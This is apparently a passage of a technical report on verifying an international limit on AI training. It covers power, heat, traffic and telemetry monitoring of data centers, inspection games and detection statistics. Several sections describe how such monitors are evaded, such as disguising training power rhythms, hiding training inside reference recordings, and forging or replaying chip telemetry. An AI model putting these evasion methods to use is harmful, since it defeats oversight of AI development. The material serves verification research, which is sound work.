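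Reliability is the bigger problem. Voltgrid News reports that, according to CSET, the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. It also works only while a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track one being stored in a warehouse or loaded onto a ship. CSET concludes that the method would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

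An accuracy of 32 km is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China, since even Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. It is much less useful against a state that hides chips in its own territory, perhaps a few kilometers from a declared site. Timed replies would help more with chips that A's companies rent or own abroad.

A rival state might not accept the method. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. The Chip Security Act does not require remote shutdown, according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. But China would still have to trust firmware from an American company. In an agreement between rivals, both states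 would have to approve that firmware, and each would probably want its own landmarks.

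## Checking reports against power, network and heat measurements

Even if State B knows which chip signed a report, the report may leave out some of the chip's work. But computation uses electricity, gives off heat and usually moves data between machines. B can calculate how much of each to expect from the declared jobs, then compare the totals with readings from its own instruments. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*, which is meant to find undeclared work in known data centers (subgoal 2.A).

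Suppose one of A's data centers has 100,000 chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and cooling. At full load the building draws 150 megawatts. A meter with a 1% error could be wrong by 1.5 megawatts, enough to hide 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish a forbidden run, so meter error alone is not much of a threat. B will have more trouble working out how much computation 150 megawatts represents.

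### From declared jobs to expected totals

The simplest method assumes that A ran its jobs efficiently. B uses power meters to count the hours in which chips were active, and then calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful operations. A declared a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilization, the run accounts for about 42 million chip-hours. If A's engineers had secretly reached 50%, it would have needed only about 33 million, and A could have used the rest for another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

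B can prevent this by assuming 50% utilization from the start, but then an honest A that reaches only 40% cannot account for a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could help A's engineers reach the assumed efficiency, which would mean giving technology to a rival. They say utilization ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, hardware and programming.

B can also estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the electrical energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per joule. The total includes operations that chips repeat during training to save memory, so the agreement would have to limit repetition. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no such repetition.

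B could also compare patterns over time. It would run the declared job on a similar machine, record how power use or network traffic rises and falls, and look for the same pattern in A's data center. Nobody knows whether a cheater could complete the job in fewer chip-hours and still produce the same pattern.

### Power, heat and traffic

A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole building, but their readings include the power used by pumps, network switches and ordinary processors, which B has to estimate and subtract. Meters on the units that supply power to each server are more precise. Measuring every chip separately might require changing the servers.

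Baker and colleagues propose protecting the meters with seals and cameras, and having inspectors look for hidden power cables and backup generators that have no meter. B's inspectors could read the logs on site while A watches, as the IAEA does, so the meters would not need to send data out of the building. A could examine a random sample of the meters for hidden functions.

Heat provides a check on the power meters, since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. For a water-cooled building:

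heat in kilowatts = 4.2 × kilograms of water per second × temperature rise in °C

If 3,800 kilograms of water per second warm by 10 °C, they carry away about 160 megawatts. If the power meters show only 150 megawatts, about 10 megawatts are entering the building by another route, enough for 6,700 chips. Heat measurements are less precise, though. An error of 0.2 °C in the temperature rise would change the result by about 3 megawatts, or 2,000 chips, and some heat escapes through the air and walls.

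B can check A's reports against the volume of network traffic before examining what the traffic contains. Suppose A declares that a group of chips generated 10 billion tokens in a day. At about four bytes per token, the text should total 40 gigabytes. If B's tap recorded only 4 gigabytes, most of the declared text either was never generated or left by another cable.

Too much traffic is also suspicious, because chips that train together exchange far more data than sending text requires, though there may be an innocent reason, such as servers loading a new model. A could pad the traffic with meaningless data to reach the expected volume, so B still has to recompute samples of the content.

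### Why a perfect meter is not enough

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much hidden work B could rule out with an error-free power meter. The answer depends on how much energy each operation takes, which varied from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule on an Nvidia A100 chip.

| What changes the energy per operation | Highest compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from simple whole numbers to 32-bit decimals | 13.5 times |
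| The values of the numbers | 1.9 times |
| Clock speed and voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |
| Where the chip stores the numbers | 1.04 times |

A power meter records none of these. Even if B has confirmed the number format, the energy for the declared work could vary by a factor of two. B has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work really took less energy, the difference could power something else:

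most hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ least energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The study gives the result as a share of what the chip could do running the declared kind of work at full speed for the whole period.

| What B knows besides the power reading | Hidden work B cannot rule out |
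|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work takes, from a rerun at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a tested language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

The first figure is above 1 because hidden work could use a simpler number format, in which the chip runs faster. This worst case may be impossible to reach, but in a test the researchers did hide work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The lower figures apply only if B knows the clock speed. Otherwise, a rerun barely helps. No method of observing the clock speed from outside is ready to use, though an antenna beside the rack might work.

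Nobody has extended these results from one chip to a whole data center. If the 0.059 figure held for each of the 100,000 chips, the hidden work would equal that of 5,900 chips running at their theoretical peak, far more than the meter error could hide. That would be enough to finish a forbidden run in about six and a half months. Energy totals can therefore limit hidden work, but B needs other evidence to rule it out.

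### The rhythm of a training run

The timing of power use can reveal more than total energy. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, often about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated data centers where one job used 90% of the computing power, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings. It wrongly flagged 1% of recordings without a large training run.

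The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third. The program searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A's declared run, with a step every 3.75 seconds, has a rhythm of 0.27 cycles a second and would fall just outside that range. B could extend the search to slower rhythms, but each measurement would take longer.

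An operator can shape its power draw to make training look like permitted work, but the disguise has to work for the whole run. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring was still enough to detect 87% of the runs that used it. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguises that worked best raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. At 93%, A's 43-day run would take 83 days. They measured this increase on a model with only 30 million weights, so it may be different for a large one.

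Permitted work can have a similar rhythm, for example when servers process a large batch of documents. Some chips' power controls also produce one. B would therefore need recordings of normal work at each site. Data centers may also install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid. This would flatten the rhythm, so B's meters should be between the batteries and the chips.

### Kimpson's monitor for declared work

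A program that detects training may miss training disguised in a way that is new to it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead tried checking for any difference from the declared work.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor around the power supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and unrelated computation. A detection program was trained only on recordings of the permitted work, which was idling, reading prompts and writing answers. The program divides the current into five-second windows and uses 25 features of the signal to score how unusual each window is. It flags windows that score above a threshold set using separate recordings of permitted work, and it raises an alarm when it flags three out of five successive windows.

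The program flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted bursts of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, between periods of permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

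These are very good results for a small test. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so they provide little evidence about false alarms during inference. The model had 168 million weights, about 3,000 times fewer than A's, and nobody had adapted the disguises to this monitor. An alarm also means only that the work differs from the declaration. For example, computation with no AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

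The method's main weakness is the reference recordings, because B has to make them on A's chips while A controls what the chips do. If inspectors leave a permitted job out of the recordings altogether, the monitor will normally raise constant alarms while that job runs, and they will notice the mistake.

If A secretly trains a model while B is recording, the program may learn to treat training as normal, or the score needed for an alarm may be set too high, and B may not notice. In one test, training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set this score, and the monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. It raised no additional alarms on permitted work, so nothing appeared to be wrong.

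An honest mistake can have the same effect. The monitor missed all 188 bursts when the program was trained only on recordings of answer-writing but the alarm score was set using recordings that also included idling.

B's inspectors must therefore ensure that A cannot train anything during the recordings. They should also record on several days, because with a reference from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of permitted answer-writing on other days. Afterward, they can run known training jobs to check that the monitor still works, but these jobs must resemble whatever A might try to hide. In the test with 5% training, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so an ordinary test job would not have exposed the problem.

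### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

If each of the 100,000 chips had its own monitor with one false alarm every 8.8 hours, B would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Within 16 minutes, the alarms would outnumber the IAEA's verification activities in a year. This estimate is based on a single false alarm, so statistically the true figure could be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour.

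Inspectors could not follow up so many alarms, so software would have to sort them. A large training run occupies thousands of chips, so B can ignore isolated alarms and respond when many chips in one group trigger them together. At the rate in Kimpson's test, a group of 1,000 chips would produce about two false alarms a minute, while training across the whole group should set off nearly all the monitors.

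This works only if false alarms are independent. A new version of the inference software could set off every monitor at once, so A would have to declare updates in advance and let B make new recordings.

Without grouping, B could reduce the total to ten false alarms an hour only if each monitor raised fewer than one every 10,000 hours (about 14 months). A pilot with 1,000 chips could test this in a couple of days, since it would collect 30,000 chip-hours in 30 hours.

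### Telemetry or outside sensors

Instead of installing 100,000 sensors, B could use *telemetry*, the readings that chips already report about themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program on nine such readings, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings reveal no weights or training data, and collecting them does not slow the chip.

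The program was 98.2% accurate, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings that contained no training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of 100,000 chips at any moment. It detected only 43% to 87% of new disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead used an outside sensor to record the current to one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program recognized training mainly by the brief dip in power when the chip adjusts the weights. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the others. It caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises and 48% to 88% of the training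 hidden by the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised the fourth result to at least 98%.

| Method | Tested on | Readings per second | Result | Who controls the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine GPU models | 1 | 98.2% accuracy | A |
| Cable sensor (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy | B |
| Cable sensor (Kimpson) | One H200 | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | B |
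| Building meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data centers | 20 | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | B |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Who controls the readings matters more than accuracy. Telemetry passes through A's software, which could invent numbers or replay readings from an innocent job, and a better classifier would not fix this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chip protects its readings from tampering, signs them in a way that prevents replays, and starts only approved monitoring software. B would then face the same problems as with attestation. An outside sensor avoids these problems, but B needs access to the building to install and guard it.

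Telemetry is still worth collecting because forged readings also have to match the outside meters. If A's chips report an average of 0.9 kilowatts each while the meters on their servers imply 1.2, A has to explain the difference. Rahman and Tajdari made a small comparison of this kind using a smart plug on a desktop computer.

### What to do about a mismatch

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The two states should agree on the steps before they install any instruments. A reasonable order would be:

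1. Both states commit to the raw readings and job records for the period.
2. B tests its own instrument. Inspectors examine the seals and camera recordings, then switch on a known load and check that the reading rises by the right amount. For a monitor like Kimpson's, they run a known training job.
3. If the instrument passes, B trusts it over the chips' telemetry and A's job records, both of which A could have altered. If it fails, B repairs it and relies on the other instruments for that period.
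4. B compares the meters for the building, the rows and the racks to find out where the difference arises.
5. A offers an explanation, and B tests it by having A repeat the job on the same chips while inspectors watch the meters.

What the inspectors examine next depends on which readings disagree:

| Mismatch | Possible causes | What to inspect next |
|---|---|---|
| More power than the declared jobs explain | Undeclared work, or inefficient declared work | Rerun declared jobs on a metered machine; check the racks with the largest excess |
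| Less power than the declared jobs should need | Fictitious jobs, or electricity from an unmetered source | Recompute samples of the jobs; measure the heat |
| More heat than the metered power can produce | A hidden cable or generator, or a faulty heat sensor | Test the sensors; trace the power cables |
| Power fits, but traffic does not | Fictitious or mislabelled jobs, or an untapped cable | Recompute samples of the traffic; trace the network cables |
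| Telemetry disagrees with an outside sensor | Forged telemetry, or a badly calibrated sensor | Test the chip in a machine that B brings |
| Totals fit, but the pattern is unusual | Disguised training, or a permitted job missing from the reference | Recompute the jobs from that period; make a new reference recording |

The agreement also needs a deadline for the investigation, because a month of argument over a meter would give A enough time to finish a forbidden run.

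## Calculating the chance of catching a violation

An investigation starts only if one of State B's checks raises an alarm. B cannot check every record and chip, so it must calculate how likely a random sample is to expose a violation by State A, and how high that chance must be to deter A from cheating.

### How many records to check

If a share f of A's records is false, a record that B picks at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. All s records in a random sample are genuine with probability (1 − f)^s, so:

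chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − f)^s

| Share of records that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | Almost 100% | 29 |
| One in a hundred | 95% | 299 |
| One in a thousand | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding at least one false record takes 3/f random checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false. The total number of records hardly matters if it is large. If 1% are false, 300 checks work as well for ten billion records as for a hundred thousand. Sampling therefore exposes widespread fraud efficiently, but it is nearly useless against one forged step in a training run of a million steps.

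The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it does so only half the time, B has to replace f with f/2 and needs twice as many checks.

In a small collection, B does better than the formula suggests, because it never checks the same item twice. The IAEA uses an approximation for this case:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items, d is the number of false ones, and β is the highest chance of missing all the false ones that inspectors will accept. Suppose a store holds 400 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four. For a 95% chance of finding at least one empty canister, inspectors need to open 211, while the first formula would give 299. For a hall of 5,000 servers with 50 empty cases, the difference is small, and inspectors need to open 291 instead of 299.

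*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes inspecting a random sample of chips. The sample size B needs depends on the share of A's chips used for the run. To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations (69 million chip-hours) in three months, A would have to use about 32,000 of its 200,000 chips, or 16%, and a sample of 18 chips would give B a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If A used 7,900 chips for a year instead, the share would fall to 4%, and B would need a sample of 75 for the same chance.

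Slowing down the run does not help A much if the inspections continue. B inspects 18 chips every three months, or 72 in a year, which again gives it about a 95% chance of finding one that took part, though perhaps not until late in the year. This assumes that the firmware accurately logs what every chip in the run did.

### When cheating stops paying

Let g be A's gain from a violation that B misses, and L be A's loss from one that B detects, both compared with compliance. If B detects the violation with probability p, A can expect (1 − p)g − pL from cheating. This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when:

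p > g / (g + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general.

Suppose a company has promised to run an approved model but could save $20 million by secretly substituting a cheaper one. If caught, it would lose those savings and another $180 million in fines and lost business. Cheating then loses money on average once the chance of being caught, p, exceeds 20/200, or 10%. If the company used the cheaper model for 1% of its answers, eleven random checks would be enough to raise p above 10%.

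Now suppose that A's government expects a secret training run to bring a military lead worth 20 times what it would lose through sanctions. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%. B can only guess at these values, and whether A cheats depends on A's own estimate, which may include a gain that does not exist if its government is overconfident.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) brought this kind of deterrence into cryptography. Most earlier protocols either assumed that the parties followed the rules but snooped, which gave weak protection, or assumed that they might do anything, which usually made the protocols too slow to use. The covert adversary lies between these extremes, so the paper's definition of security includes a *deterrence factor*, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

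In one protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With ten copies, a single tampered copy has only a one-in-ten chance of being the one left unopened. With a similar precaution for the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor of 1/2 and ten give about 9/10. Users can choose the level of deterrence by setting the number of copies, though more copies require more computation.

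The strictest of their definitions also ensures that a cheater gains nothing from an attempt that the others detect. Without this, as Aumann and Lindell remark, the situation is like letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. An AI agreement has this problem, because an alarm in the last week of a training run does not erase the model. If A keeps a share k of the gain even after B detects the violation, the condition becomes:

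p > g / ((1 − k)g + L)

For the company, this raises the threshold only from 10% to 11%, even if it keeps all its savings. For a state whose gain is 20 times its loss, the threshold passes 100% once k exceeds 5%, so even certain detection would not deter the state unless the violation was caught before the run had yielded 5% of its value. When the potential gain is this large relative to the loss, detecting a violation early matters more than raising the detection probability by a few points.

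In Cankaya's account, cheating is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by what the cheater would lose if exposed, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss includes only the punishment, the condition applies to a cheater who keeps the whole gain even when caught.

Cankaya also points out that B has an advantage because a covert attacker must stay hidden every time, unlike an open one, which can try as often as it likes. If each act in a violation carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, twenty acts carry a combined risk of 64%. The advantage disappears if A has found one reliable trick, because repeating it adds little risk.

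### Why both sides should be unpredictable

These calculations treat B's inspections as fixed, but A will adapt to B's habits. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events in a longer series, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing to cases where an opponent plans around the test.

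The smallest interesting case has two months and one inspection. A can cheat at most once, and can see whether B inspects. An inspection always detects cheating in the same month, but never detects earlier cheating. B scores 1 for catching A and −1 for missing a violation, and A's score is the negative of B's.

| | A complies in January | A cheats in January |
|---|---|---|
| **B inspects in January** | −1 (A cheats safely in February) | 1 (B catches A) |
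| **B waits** | 0 (A also complies in February, when B will inspect) | −1 (A gets away with it) |

No predictable plan works for either side. If B always inspects in January, A cheats in February, and if B always waits until February, A cheats in January. If A always cheats in January, B inspects then, and if A never cheats in January, B saves its inspection for February.

Suppose B inspects in January with probability x. A's expected score from cheating in January is (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. If A waits, it can cheat safely in February whenever B has used up its inspection, so its expected score is x. B minimizes the better of A's two options by making them equal, at x = 1/3. By similar reasoning, A cheats in January with probability 1/3. B then catches A one time in nine, A gets away with a violation four times in nine, and A complies throughout four times in nine. A's average score is 1/3.

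A solution for any number of periods and inspections appears in the work of von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. For a single violation with the scores above, A's average score over n months with m inspections is:

(ways to choose m months from n − 1) / (ways to choose at most m months from n)

Over twelve months, this comes to 0.85 with one inspection, 0.42 with four and 0.18 with six. In practice, B does not learn whether A cheated in a month without an inspection, but von Stengel proves that B's best schedule is the same whether or not it learns this. If the penalty for cheating is heavier, B should save its inspection for the last month more often, since the threat alone does more to deter cheating in the earlier months.

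Real inspections are often less random than the inspectors think. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that fines from ticket inspections covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In theory, the two should balance. Avenhaus found that the rate of inspections was about right for the fare and the fine, but regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors. An operator has the same advantage if it learns which days B's team books hotel rooms.

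B also has to divide its inspectors among sites. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers two inspected parties. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the detection probability than the one before, the inspector should spread its effort over both. If each extra unit adds more, the inspector should choose one party at random and concentrate on it. Random checks of records fit the first case, since the hundredth check adds less than the first. A physical search may fit the second, because a team too small to cover every exit may find almost nothing.

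### Announcing the odds

In the two-month game, B gains whatever A loses. In reality, B would prefer A to comply, and catching A is bad for B too because it means the agreement has failed.

Suppose B loses half a point when it catches A, instead of gaining one. B still inspects in January with probability 1/3, because that probability depends on A's payoffs, which haven't changed. But A now cheats in January with probability 2/3. Counting February as well, A commits a violation with probability 7/9.

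Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector can do better by announcing its policy first. B publishes the odds of inspecting in each month but not the date, which it draws using a device that A can check, such as the digital coin flip described earlier. If the chance of a January inspection is even slightly above one in three, A does better to comply in January. A then violates in February only if B has already used its inspection, which happens about one time in three. B's average loss falls from 2/3 to about 1/3, while A does about as well as before.

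B has to commit to the result of the draw because it would otherwise be tempted to skip inspections. Once B expects A to comply in January, inspecting that month looks like a waste, and if A knows that B will reason this way, A can cheat. A binding draw forces B to inspect even when it expects to find nothing.

The remaining violations happen because B runs out of inspections. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set the average frequency of inspections, using a public random draw, instead of fixing their number. In this example, A's gain equals its loss, so a separate draw each month with a chance of inspection just above 50% would deter A in both months. B would still carry out about one inspection on average, but it would need enough staff for two because the draws would sometimes require inspections in both months.

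### Adding layers adds false alarms

Suppose three layers detect a forbidden run in a given month with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If they fail independently, which is a strong assumption, all three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so B has a 94% chance of at least one alarm.

False alarms add up too. If each layer raises a false alarm in 5% of months, B has a 14% chance of at least one in any month and an 84% chance of at least one over a year. B can reduce false alarms by waiting until several layers raise an alarm, but it will then miss more violations.

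| B acts when | Detects a violation | Acts on false alarms alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer raises an alarm | 94% | 14% of months |
| At least two layers do | 65% | 0.7% of months |
| All three do | 21% | 0.01% of months |

The chance that an alarm reflects a real violation also depends on how likely a violation was beforehand. If B thinks there is a 2% chance of a forbidden run in any month, at least one alarm raises that to only 12%, so sanctions after a single alarm would usually punish an innocent state. Alarms from two or more layers raise the chance to 65%.

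It is better to follow a single alarm with a different kind of test. If that test confirms 90% of real violations and clears 90% of false alarms, the whole procedure detects 85% of violations and wrongly accuses A in 1.4% of months. The drawback is the time the second test takes.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If an honest A faces a false alarm with probability α, and each costs it c, cheating does not pay when:

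p > (g + αc) / (g + L)

This follows from Avenhaus, with the symbols changed. Suppose A's gain from cheating equals its loss from detection, so the threshold without false alarms is 50%. If B punishes every alarm as a violation, a false alarm harms A as much as detection does (c = L), and a false-alarm rate of 14% raises the threshold to 57%. In the extreme case, a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply.

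B can usually adjust the sensitivity of its instruments, and a more sensitive setting detects more violations but raises more false alarms. In Avenhaus's solution, B announces the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party no longer gains by cheating, and always inspects. An instrument set to avoid all false alarms may be too insensitive to deter cheating.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, conclude that inspectors may ignore false alarms when planning visits, because the effect is normally very small. They consider a nuclear plant with a thorough inspection at the end of the year and two surprise visits before it. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. If each visit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a penalty worth half a year's gain is enough to deter cheating. In their example, false alarms raise the required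 penalty to about 0.63 of a year's gain.

That is reasonable for two visits a year, especially as their model assumes that inspectors can always clear up a false alarm, but not for 100,000 sensors that together raise thousands of alarms an hour. With that many alarms, the burden of investigating them could determine whether the system works.

### The weakest route

The 94% applies only to a violation that all three layers can observe, not to a run in a secret building. B therefore has to calculate p separately for each way of cheating, and compare it with the gain from cheating in that way. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

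| How A could cheat | Gain, as a multiple of the loss | Detection needed | Detection achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses of an approved model | 0.1 | 9% | 20% |
| An undeclared run on known chips | 1.5 | 60% | 94% |
| The same run at a hidden site | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |

B should not rely on its average chance of detection, 51%, because A will choose the hidden site. Raising the chance of detection there from 40% to just over 60% would change A's decision, but raising the 94% to 99% would not. The 20% in the first row is low but sufficient, since A would gain little from that violation. B should therefore spend its next dollar on the search for hidden chips rather than on a better network tap.

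### Ambiguous alarms

In Aumann and Lindell's model, the honest parties know for certain when they have detected cheating. In practice, a mismatch may have an innocent cause. Cankaya warns against escalating on unclear evidence, citing the overconfident judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Allowing for honest errors makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose B reruns 1,000 of the million steps in A's declared training run, and chip faults have corrupted 4,000 of the million, the top of the range given earlier. An honest A would fail about four checks on average. To keep the risk of accusing an honest A below 1%, B has to tolerate up to nine failures. A could then forge 2,000 steps with only an 8% chance of exceeding the limit. B would have a 95% chance of catching A only if A forged almost 12,000 steps. If there were no faults and B tolerated no failures, B would have the same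 chance of catching A at 3,000 forged steps.

The size of the allowance depends on how often chips fail. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of temporary memory errors, one that found rates of up to one per billion device-hours and another that found up to thirty. At those rates, A's declared run of 42 million chip-hours would contain at most one or two such errors, and B could allow almost no failures. The much higher estimate covers chips that silently corrupt a number, so it may not conflict with these rates. Measuring fault rates on the actual hardware before the agreement starts would reduce the room for cheating.

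Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a computation when the results differ widely. This resolves a mismatch caused by a fault in the rerun, but not one caused by a fault in the original run, because A has already committed to the wrong result and every correct rerun will disagree with it.

B also has to convince other states, since A loses little if nobody believes the accusation. If B detects 94% of violations but persuades other states only half the time, A has a 47% chance of facing consequences for a violation. That is below the 60% needed to deter an undeclared run in the example above.

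Cryptographers have extended the covert-adversary model so that a party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that it can use to prove the cheating to outsiders, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. Some of the evidence in an AI agreement could work similarly. If A cannot produce the data behind a hash that both sides recorded, any third party can see that A has broken its promise to keep the data, whereas an odd pattern in a power reading proves much less.

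## Testing whether the layers can fail together

State B's 94% chance of detecting a forbidden run assumes that its three layers, which detect the run with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, fail independently. Suppose instead that all three send their data to the same analysis computer, and that there is a 20% chance State A secretly controls it. If A controls it, B detects nothing. Otherwise the layers work as before, so B's overall chance of detection is 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%. If A would gain four times as much from an undetected run as it would lose by being caught, B needs a chance above 80% to deter it, so the shared computer makes cheating worthwhile for A.

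Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Adding similar layers does little to prevent it. A fourth layer with a 70% chance of detection would raise the total only to 79% if it used the same computer, and no number of such layers could raise it above 80%. A layer with only a 30% chance of detection would raise the total to 83% if it reached B by another route.

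### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate this effect for groups of similar components. A risk handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the *beta-factor model*, which divides a component's chance of failure, Q, into two parts. A share β of failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest affect one component at a time. For n components, this gives:

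chance that all fail ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

Suppose B installs three identical power meters, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, B loses all three about once in a million months. If β is 10%, B loses them about once in a thousand months, and a fourth meter would make almost no difference.

The model ignores causes that disable two meters but spare the third. According to the NRC, plant operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, though it remains useful when data are scarce. The NRC's own models use records of how many components failed each time. If, of 100 recorded failures in groups of three components, 95 affected one component, three affected two and two affected all three, B would lose all three meters about once in 5,000 months.

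AI verification has no such records, so any β would be a guess. B can still use the model to see how much the result depends on that guess. With a β of 1% instead of 10%, for example, B would lose all three meters once in 10,000 months.

NRC guidance groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two meters of the same model in the same room belong in the same group. But products developed independently can also fail together.

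### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority answer. Its benefits depend on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

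Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of those cases too.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

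Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small, that the programmers had followed no strict development process, and that they had tested too little. In UCLA's study, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can also cause failures on the same input, and many did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a later test of 20 programs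 from four universities, run by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, that group also had to reject the assumption that the programs failed independently.

A stricter process might remove some shared faults, but the critics had no controlled experiment showing that it would. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and they did not call the method useless. By their figures, an average program failed in 700 of the million cases, while a majority vote among three programs failed in about 40. Redundancy helped a great deal, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once.

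### Why the same cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how programs could fail together even if their authors worked in complete isolation. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If the difficulty of an input is the share of all possible programs that would fail on it, then for two programs chosen at random:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

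Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all are equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining inputs causes one program in ten to fail. An average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 10,000, but in this example they both fail on one in 1,000.

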